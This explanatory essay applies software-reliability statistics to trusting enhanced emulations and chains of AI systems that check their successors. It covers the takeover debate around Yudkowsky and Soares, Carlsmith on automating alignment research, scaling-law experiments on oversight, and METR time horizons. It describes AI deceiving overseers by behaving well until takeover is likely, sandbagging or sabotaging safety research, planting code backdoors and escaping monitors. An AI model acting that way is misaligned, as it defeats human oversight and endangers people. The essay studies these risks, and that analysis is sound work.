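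Butler and Finelli asked instead how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that only just met its requirement. They used a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. The average wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

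Fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem. Testers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove each fault and extend the line to predict the reliability of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 after a few repairs. The line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and that the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear. Even this prediction assumes that the line stays straight many orders of magnitude beyond the data, and Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a model accurate for moderately reliable software would remain accurate for extremely reliable software. Rare faults can also be numerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused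 an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### Even odds of another thousand hours

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record says about the future. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, that the test conditions represent real use, and that the observer starts out treating every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives the observer's new belief about λ as the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the new belief gives

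P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. With 95% confidence, we can predict failure-free operation for only one nineteenth of the time the system has already run, or about 53 hours. The same assumptions give 3/t₀ as the 95% upper bound on λ, which agrees with the rule of three.

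Littlewood and Strigini call the assumption of complete ignorance rather unrealistic, because engineers usually have some reason to trust what they have built. They therefore tried the calculation with an observer who had stronger beliefs. In their example, she sees the system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, she must have put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the test raised her estimate by only four percentage points.

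Most of the confidence has to come from sources other than testing, such as the record of the method used to build the system. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12. On this reasoning, a project that had enhanced its emulations ten times without corrupting them would still face about an 8% chance of corruption at the eleventh step, assuming that step resembles the first ten.

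Civil aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence of good engineering practice rather than a statistical demonstration that their software meets the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position as a demand for a very low failure probability that nobody can prove, so that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Under British nuclear guidance, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms in case it failed. Similarly, Bostrom's institution is meant to contain a few corrupted emulations that the tests have missed.

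### Many copies instead of many years

The n in the rule of three is the total number of trials, whether one machine performs them or a thousand do. Strigini (2021) gives the example of driverless cars, which would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, so 1,250 cars could do it in one year.

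Testing many copies at once can replace years of testing one copy if each copy meets its own representative sample of the conditions of real use. Identical copies share every design fault, but the calculation still holds if their inputs differ, because a shared fault then has more chances to appear. If a thousand copies fly the same simulated flight, they only repeat one test. Adding copies also won't reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from the test conditions.

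The chance of failure must also stay the same however long a copy has been running. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, testers have to measure it separately at each stage of the mission. Running 10,000 copies for one hour each gives 10,000 observations of the first hour and none of the hundredth.

Both conditions matter for minds that can be copied. Suppose a project runs 1,000 copies of an emulation for a year in varied circumstances, and none betrays its trust. If the risk is constant, the project can be 95% confident that it is below 0.3% per emulation per year. That would still allow up to 30 betrayals a year among 10,000 working emulations. But if long experience corrupts the emulations and most go wrong in their sixth year, testing ten copies for six years would expose a problem that testing 10,000 copies for one year would miss.

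Running the emulations faster would shorten that wait. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap simulation has made much longer tests feasible. They add that the doubt is then about whether the simulated surroundings are accurate and whether each result is judged correctly. For an emulation, the simulation might have to include other people, and the judgement would be about the emulation's motives.

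Copies of a mind can also fail the independence condition in a way that copies of a flight computer cannot. If one emulation decides to behave well until it has a better opportunity, its copies will probably make the same decision for the same reasons, and a thousand clean records would then be repeated observations of one decision.

Examiners face the same difficulty. Engineers once hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two of them would fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some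 inputs are hard for everyone.

A feasible test also cannot show that versions of a very reliable program fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures, even though they were hundreds of times as frequent as independence implied. A panel of unenhanced peers, especially one copied from a few people, could likewise share blind spots that a feasible test would miss. Approval of an enhanced emulation by ten members may therefore be little better evidence than approval by one.

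### What the old version's record is worth

The discussion so far has assumed that the system stays the same during and after the test, but enhancement is a deliberate change to the system. The strictest view is that the record from before the change then counts for nothing. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think this is too strict, because small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do.

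A recent case shows why engineers worry about such changes. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to take immediate precautions. The request covered about 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). The aircraft had the newest software in the affected flight-control computer, and Airbus determined that restoring the previous version removed the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*.

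Littlewood and Strigini considered a plan very like Bostrom's, in which engineers make a series of small improvements and leave each in service long enough to build up a convincing record. This can work for a machine if the engineers understand how each part affects the whole, although strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to another. In software, a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, and in some large systems repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. There is also no accepted measure of similarity between programs that engineers could use to work out how much of the old version's record carries over to the new one. The earlier illustration of step size relied on smaller changes bringing smaller risks, which engineers cannot take for granted in software.

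Salako and colleagues try to work out how much the old record should count. The assessor states how confident she is that the new situation is no worse than the old one, along with a few other beliefs she can defend. The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In their example, a driverless car moves to a new city, and its maker wants 95% confidence that it causes at most one fatal accident in 100 million miles. The maker is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that. Without the old city's record, the car would have to drive 75.5 million miles in the new city without a fatality. If the maker is also 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, a long clean record in the old city can reduce that distance, in some cases to zero.

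But after about 500 million miles, further success in the old city starts to lower confidence that the car is safe in the new one. The maker has allowed a 5% chance that the car is less safe after the move, without saying how much less. In the worst case, the car was almost perfect in the old city and is unacceptable in the new one. Each clean mile in the old city makes it more likely that the car was almost perfect there, and so makes this worst case more likely too. A project that enhances minds would have the same problem if it relied on the excellent conduct of the unenhanced minds but could not put a bound on how much worse the enhanced ones might be.

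The old record may be worth little even before confidence starts to fall. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The car is the same in both seasons, and they leave changes to its software for future work.

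### Extending trust a little at a time

Testers who cannot justify trust in a system for its whole lifetime may still be able to justify it for the next few months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. A new type might make only about 1,000 test flights, whereas the A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights. But the new type starts with a small fleet, and the regulator initially needs confidence only in, say, its first six months. If those pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

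Bishop and colleagues work out how far ahead such a record allows operators to look. They start from a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have one, let s be the chance that it would have got through its past operation without an accident anyway. After a clean record, the probability of no accident over a future period k times as long is

[P + (1 − P)s^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)s].

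Since nobody knows s, they use the value that makes the probability of no accident smallest. That value corresponds to a fault rare enough to have escaped notice so far but common enough to appear soon. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst value of s is about 0.69, and the probability of no accident is 94%. The table gives the prior confidence an operator needs to predict further ahead.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% | Prior confidence needed for 99% |
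|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

If an operator knows nothing about a system beforehand, a clean record gives her only a 50% chance of another clean run of the same length. If she was already 82% confident that the system had no dangerous faults, that chance rises to 95%. But to predict a clean run 100 times as long as the record, she has to be about as confident before the test as she wants to be after it.

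These multiples refer to total operation across the fleet, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. With k at 5, one year of safe operation by a fleet of constant size gives enough confidence for five more years. If new vehicles have been arriving at a steady rate since the start and continue to do so, that first year gives enough confidence for only about another year and five months. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could slow production to keep the risk within bounds. A project that can copy minds at will might need a similar limit on the number of copies.

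Their method applies only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, past use is a fair sample of future use, and there have been no accidents. A single accident destroys the confidence that the method has built up. They expect it to suit vehicles that do simple tasks in controlled places such as mines. For cars on public roads, which receive frequent software updates, it would apply only between updates unless the maker could show that each update left the car at least as safe as before. An emulation that is repeatedly enhanced is more like these cars, and so are AI models, whose developers must decide how often to retest them.

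The prior confidence also has to reflect any doubt about the estimate itself. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but allows a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100. She should then assume a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of which comes from that 10% chance. For minds above the validated range, doubt about the tests would probably dominate the risk estimate in the same way.

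### Updates that an agent writes for itself

Some AI agents already propose changes to their own prompts, memory, tools and working procedures. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a statistical rule for deciding which changes to keep. Testers freeze the proposed version, then try it on fresh tasks that played no part in its design. They compare it with the current version on the main objectives, and with a fixed reference version on a list of abilities it must not lose.

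The rule also allows for an evaluator that flatters the new version. On a second set of fresh tasks, the testers compare the everyday evaluator with a more trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of human judges. For each measure they calculate a cautious estimate of the true gain,

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c)/m),

where d is the average gain that the everyday evaluator reports on n tasks and w is its average exaggeration on m others. The square roots are safety margins for sampling error, and e and c are the chances that each margin proves too small. The update passes if L reaches a required improvement on at least one main objective and no protected ability appears to fall by more than a set tolerance. It must also satisfy fixed rules, for instance about which tools the agent may use, and get through a limited trial in real use.

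If every update faces the same test, an agent that keeps proposing them will eventually get a bad one through by luck. Lonkar therefore reduces e and c with every attempt, which keeps the chance that the statistical tests ever wrongly accept an update below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The fixed reference version guards against gradual decline, as Bostrom's panel of original emulations does. If the testers replace it, they must compare the new reference with the old one and add the permitted loss to a running total.

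Lonkar tested the rule only in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. When the evaluator exaggerated gains by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, and the corrected rule did so in none. This is largely due to the set-up, because the exaggeration was big enough to make a harmful update look like a clear improvement. When the exaggeration was 0.10 or zero, neither rule accepted any harmful updates. The correction also blocked good updates. With 5,000 tasks in each set, the corrected rule accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, depending on the exaggeration, and it needed 20,000 tasks per set to accept them all.

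The rule deals with average scores, so it would not detect the rare catastrophic failures that worry aircraft designers. A catastrophe in one task out of 10,000 lowers an average score by at most 0.0001, while the simulation tolerated a loss of 0.20 in a protected ability. Lonkar also states that the guarantee covers only the task distributions that testers declare in advance, and does not establish that an agent is generally safe or will cope with arbitrary changes in its tasks. Within those distributions, the guarantee is only as good as the reference procedure. If the agent becomes more capable than the people or programs that carry out that procedure, the testers will need another way to measure their evaluator's error.

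## AI generations that check their successors: the argument and the experiments

Lonkar's correction depends on a reference procedure that the agent has not outgrown. One way to keep such a procedure is to let the examiners improve along with the agent. Each generation of AI systems would help people train and test a slightly more capable one, and each generation that passed would examine the next. The plan resembles Bostrom's review panel, but the examiners would be AI systems that did not start out as copies of people.

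An online essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, argues that having each generation of AI check its successor could work. It is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill us all. The essay accepts that AI might take over but disputes that anyone can be more than 98% sure of it, the confidence it attributes to Yudkowsky.

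### A slightly better successor each time

The chain starts with AI agents that are about as capable as a good human researcher and that developers have reason to trust. The developers have them work on making more capable systems safe. The essay's example is 10,000 emulations of the best researchers running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years' worth of research in a year. The agents would build a successor slightly more capable than themselves that people could still trust, and the successor would do the same for the next generation, so no generation would have to judge a mind far beyond its own.

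According to the essay, the plan does more than hide a large step inside many small ones, because the labour available for checking grows along the way. A more capable system does work that is harder to evaluate, but the system just below it is more capable too. In the discussion under the essay, its author gives the example of superintelligences building Dyson spheres, vast structures that would collect a star's energy. People could not check that work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could. A still weaker one would have checked that superintelligence, and so on back to a system that people had aligned themselves.

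If this is right, the chance of missing a fault stays about the same from step to step. In the earlier illustration of step size, that made the difference between a total risk of 4% and 13%.

The first agents would not have to be trustworthy in every situation. They may not need to pass what the essay calls the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. The essay says most people would fail this test. Developers might start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They could ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and then ask that system to build one that people can trust with leadership or diplomacy. If each round widens the range of situations in which the AI follows instructions, a partly trustworthy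 system could lead to a fully trustworthy one.

An agent limited to 12-month tasks has no obvious way to judge work that takes 24 months. The essay suggests that many such agents could share the scoring of one successor, or that the examiners could have an answer key. For example, they might collect hard forecasting questions about past events and withhold the outcomes from the successor. An examiner that knows who won an election can grade a forecast it could not have made itself. An answer key is a good way to check ability, but it is hard to use for motives because there is no record of what a new kind of agent does when it has real power.

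Readers of the essay raised other doubts. One is that small risks add up, as they do in Armstrong's chain. If an AI's good motives have a 98% chance of surviving each step, they have only about an even chance of surviving 34 steps. The reader who proposed the 98% figure added that the chain has to begin with an aligned system, and that a system too weak to be dangerous may not be aligned.

Success with one generation also may not prepare the examiners for the next. Developers mostly correct one kind of misbehaviour after another, so trustworthiness looks more like a large collection of separate lessons than a single property that an AI might keep as it became more intelligent. An AI that has learned not to invent facts is a better examiner as a result, but it may be no better at noticing that its successor flatters people. Similarly, in computer security, engineers fix holes all the time,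 but new features open others, and the number of holes does not fall to zero.

### The step that earlier tests cannot cover

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific objection, which would apply even if every other step went well. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they distinguish the period before AI is able to kill everyone from the period after. Developers must align AI in the first period, while they can survive a failed test, and it must stay aligned in the second. However many generations there are, one will be the first that could overpower humanity, and all the evidence from earlier generations will come from systems that could not.

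They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. During the trial, the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his restraint is weak evidence about whether he would later order the army to intimidate parliament. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters.

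An example with invented numbers shows why small steps may not help. Suppose every generation of an AI has bad motives and would lose as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. If that chance is 1% for the first generation and rises by one percentage point with each new one, generation 51 is the first to try. Generation 51 is barely more capable than generation 50, and the first 50 generations would have the same clean records as loyal AIs.

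Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that testers could solve this with either of two methods Bostrom suggested, staging temptations and reading an AI's thoughts. Being told about a weapon puts an AI in a different position from building one and understanding it in detail. Testers would have to interpret the AI's thoughts with a theory that nobody had tested on stronger minds. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, because it would also have to work the first time.

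Yudkowsky and Soares also draw an analogy with physics. Suppose aliens had promised humanity great wealth if it made an interstellar delivery and destruction if it failed, and scientists had then discovered Newtonian mechanics. The scientists could have cited the theory's enormous number of successful predictions as a reason to go ahead. The evidence against them would have been a few small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. But Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, so the delivery would have failed.

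The replies mostly question whether the change would be so abrupt. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. In the discussion under it, an alignment researcher argues that there would be many generations of Bobs, which might start with an intern's work, go on to manage teams, and perhaps become real mayors. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks this is highly unlikely and expects a series of growing failures that developers can learn from.

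Another participant accepts that AI would operate in new conditions but doubts that this has to matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Defenders of the book answer that gradual progress does not remove the gap. Developers may catch several generations misbehaving and improve their monitoring each time. But the first time the monitoring faces an AI that really could take over, a miss will be fatal, and developers won't be able to repeat the test.

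The 50 clean records in the example also depend on every AI being willing to wait. An AI that expects developers to replace it has less to lose by trying early. If it would lose only a tenth as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it should try as soon as its chance of success exceeds about 9%. Most such attempts would fail, and the failures would warn people. One participant who sides with Yudkowsky and Soares allows for early attempts, but still thinks an AI that is 95% likely to succeed is in a new situation.

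The replies give some reason to expect that bad motives would show early, but they don't provide a criterion for the first generation that could win. If developers corrected the fault in generation 10 and the next 20 generations behaved well, the correction might have worked, or the later generations might have been more patient.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the book that AI could not do the safety research itself. They say that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem (p. 190, quoted in the essay). The essay replies that no single AI has to be a genius, because thousands of agents that people trust with year-long research tasks could work together, and it questions why 1,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. Even if the copies didn't want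 to, somebody would still have to judge their research.

### Which safety research people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith proposes aiming for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could do the latter could also do the former, and he thinks it is probably much easier. People would also only have to check work at about the level of the best human research, at least at first.

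An evaluator can examine a piece of work or how it was produced. A physicist can read a textbook on string theory and judge whether it is accurate, while someone who cannot follow the mathematics might ask who wrote it and whether they were competent and honest. Most evaluation combines the two. When we read a colleague's paper, we usually have good reason to believe that its author was trying to do good work. We may have less reason to believe this of an AI, in which case we have to rely more on examining the paper itself.

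How well people can judge the work depends on the field. Judging is easiest when a single number measures success, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. Some safety research also has such a measure. For example, developers can measure how often a model flatters its users and try to reduce that rate.

Much other safety research resembles biology or physics. Researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and make further testable predictions. They can't settle these arguments with a single number, but scientists have a good record of settling them eventually. Carlsmith attributes much of this record to experimental feedback and to mathematics, where people are fairly good at telling whether a proof is right.

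Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are much harder to evaluate, because people can only think and argue about them. Carlsmith calls such research conceptual. In safety research, it includes working out how an AI might cause a disaster, choosing an overall strategy, and judging proposals that nobody can test yet. Experts disagree about these questions for decades, so their approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

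Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the evaluation of the rest of the research. Large numbers of AIs working as researchers could test ways of helping people judge difficult arguments and study what happens inside a model while it works. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that people can't evaluate.

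There may be limits to how far AI can extend a person's judgement. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the job divided into small parts and AI systems debating the difficult points in front of them. Top physicists might be in the same position when judging superhuman physics.

When people can no longer judge an AI's work, they have to rely on what they know about the AI itself, and use its conduct on tasks they can check to infer how it behaves on tasks they can't. This is Kane's extrapolation step again, and a scheming AI could defeat it by being honest only where it expects a check. It could also sabotage the research or deliberately do less than its best. Carlsmith treats these dangers separately from failures that can occur without a hidden plan. For example, an AI may have learned to please its examiners,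 or they may not know how to judge its work.

Deciding whether a successor is safe is partly conceptual work, because it means combining experiments, measurements and arguments into one judgement of risk. Each generation in the chain would therefore have to do some conceptual research, which is the kind people are worst at checking.

Carlsmith also considers what to do if AI researchers at the level of the best human experts could not solve the problem even with unlimited time. People could then decide never to build superintelligence, or they could enhance human researchers, perhaps by making emulations. The second option would bring them back to Bostrom's proposal.

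### From weak teachers to weak overseers

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI. In one well-known method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may be less capable than either. An AI that could mislead the judge on its own will find this harder if an equally capable opponent points out its mistakes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the conditions under which debate stays sound even if a debater uses obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find.

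In related research on training, Burns and colleagues reported in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can sometimes give better answers than those it was trained on, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher makes occasional arithmetic mistakes may learn the rule and make fewer mistakes. This effect would help a chain of AI generations if each successor learned the intended task without copying its teacher's errors. But a capable successor might also learn which answers its teacher was likely to accept, and the teacher would then rate convincing but wrong answers highly.

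Neither approach shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play games in which one side acts as an overseer and the other tries to defeat it. In their version of debate, the judge is the overseer and both debaters count as adversaries, even though one of them argues for the truth.

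They gave every model two ratings for each game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, the overseer's chance of winning is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. An overseer 200 points behind should win about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind about 9%.

The researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, as a measure of general ability, and plotted the models' game ratings against it. They expected a line that was flat for models too weak to play, rose as models improved, and became flat again once there was nothing left to learn. The results had roughly this shape in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The upper flat part corresponds to a test's ceiling.

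### Results of the four games

In Mafia, five villagers, who represent the overseers, try to identify a sixth player who is secretly working against them. More capable models were better in both roles, but performance as villagers improved faster with capability.

The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four collections. On three of the collections, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters did not win more often. On the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much with capability. With only 20 questions per collection, luck alone could easily move the result for any particular judge and pair of debaters by ten percentage points.

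The third game used 225 short computer programs. The adversary had to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that produces a wrong result for a particular input, and the overseer had to say whether the program contained one. More capable adversaries did considerably better, mainly because they produced working backdoors more often, while more capable overseers did barely better. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. Even the strongest adversaries won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

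Wargames was a written simulation in which an AI tried to escape from a fictional company while another AI monitored it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated five months of events and decided whether the escape had succeeded. Each pair of models played 50 games. Models with greater general ability did better as monitors but performed about the same as the escaping AI.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the highest estimated success rate.

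| Game | Overseers as general ability rises | Adversaries as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve faster | Improve | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Stay about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoors | Hardly improve | Improve | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about level | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, but it is barely above chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Overseers in Wargames gain more from general ability than their adversaries do, but they start so far behind that Wargames still has the lowest estimate.

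The estimates generally fall as the gap widens. An online summary by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success drops to about zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 points. In debate, however, the estimates level off near 50%.

The weakest model in the experiments had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest 1377, a difference of 274, so no pair was 400 points apart. For larger gaps, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines, assuming that the lines would not level off. The true success rates would be lower than the estimates if overseers reached their ceiling before adversaries did, and higher if adversaries reached theirs first. The general ratings come from users' votes on which of two answers they prefer, so they partly measure how pleasing a model is.

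In the first three games, the experimenters could count the overseers' mistakes because they knew who the Mafia was, which answer was correct, and which programs contained a backdoor. Wargames had no such answer key, and its results depend on the narrator's judgement. Developers who ask one generation of AI whether the next is trustworthy also have no answer key, so they cannot tell how often its answers are wrong.

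Unlike the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, the adversaries were ordinary models instructed to play a part. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained over time to work against their overseers, but they could not retrain many of the models because companies controlled them. An overseer in these games also has information about what kind of opponent to look for, while in practice it would have to find out whether there was an opponent at all.

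### How many intermediate overseers?

A chain can fail at any step, so a project has to weigh small gaps against a larger number of steps. Engels and colleagues worked out the best number under simplifying assumptions. Let g be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let d be the difference between their ratings in the game. Divide g into n equal steps, and suppose that one point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. At each step, the adversary's rating is then higher than the overseer's by d − g + g/n. For the chain to succeed, the overseer has to win every time, and the probability of that is

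P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

In one example, g is 500 and d is 300. With a single step, the overseer faces an adversary rated 300 points higher and has a 15.1% chance of winning. With two steps, the adversary is rated only 50 points higher in each game, so the overseer has a 42.9% chance of winning each one and an 18.4% chance of winning both. The formula gives the following results for longer chains.

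| Steps | Adversary's rating minus overseer's | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |

Two steps are best, but they help only a little. As the steps become very small, the difference in ratings approaches d − g, or −200, and the overseer's chance of winning each step approaches 76%. This is its chance against an adversary of equal general ability, and adding more intermediate overseers cannot raise it further. Since the overseer would still lose about a quarter of the time at each step, a long chain of overseers will almost certainly fail somewhere.

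To find the best n in general, let q be 10^((d − g + g/n)/400), differentiate P(n), and set the result to zero. This gives

(g ln 10 / 400n) × q / (1 + q) = ln(1 + q).

The equation has no exact solution in ordinary functions, so Engels and colleagues tried every n from 1 to 20 on a computer. But they could solve it approximately when the game strongly favours the overseer. In that case q is tiny, both q/(1 + q) and ln(1 + q) are close to q, and the equation reduces to

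n = g ln 10 / 400 ≈ g / 174.

The best number of steps is then about three for a gap of 500 points and about nine for a gap of 1,500. When d equals g, an overseer has an even chance against an adversary of equal ability, and Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best. Their calculations gave the same result for games more favourable to the adversary. An extra step in such a game adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose.

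Substituting the simple formula for n back into P(n) also shows how reliable the examiners would have to be. The chain's total chance of failure is about 2.7 times the number of steps times the chance of failure against an adversary of equal ability. Engels and colleagues mention an American standard for nuclear reactors that limits the risk of core damage to one in 10,000 per year. For a chain spanning a 500-point gap to have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, an examiner could miss an equally able adversary only about once in 78,000 games. By the rule of three, testers would need about 235,000 games without a miss to be 95% confident of that, all against adversaries whose guilt they had established in some other way.

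Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines instead of this simplified formula because the two roles do not gain equally from general ability in the four games they tested. In Mafia, debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In the backdoor game, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps, because adversaries gain more from general ability than overseers do. For such tasks, Bostrom's advice to enhance minds in small steps would be wrong once the gap was large.

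Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. Successive overseers may fail on the same cases, as separately written versions of a program often do. The calculation also assumes that a system that loses to its overseer becomes a faithful overseer for the next step. But catching an adversary shows only that it is bad. Developers would still have to change its motives and check that the change had worked.

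The same arithmetic applies to later generations. If people have a probability p of permanently losing control with each new generation, the probability that they are still in control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ), where τ is the number of years between generations. If p is 10%, this probability falls to one half after 6.6 generations. That is just over three years if a new generation appears every six months, and more than 13 if one appears every two years. A slower schedule gives developers more time, but it makes each generation safer only if they use that time to reduce p.

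## METR's measure of task length, calibrated on human workers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in terms of skilled people's working time, which is easier to relate to everyday work than ratings like those in the oversight games. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To find it, METR needs tasks that people can finish but that are too hard for the model, and few such tasks remain for the strongest models.

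### Reading a horizon off a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful workers' times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person took two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.

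METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as in item response theory. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its human time. If t is the length of the task, H the model's horizon and s the steepness of the curve, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s·log₂(t/H))).

When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR estimated H for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If s were 0.6, an invented value, the formula would give GPT-5 a 25% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours, an 80% chance on one that takes 28 minutes, and a 99% chance only on one that takes about 40 seconds. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%, because a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

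The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore learns much less from six runs of one task than from one run of each of six tasks.

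### Whose hours?

METR times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer or a recent hire would be. Someone who already knew the project could often finish sooner. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists ways the tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, no task involves other agents, and mistakes do lasting damage in very few of them.

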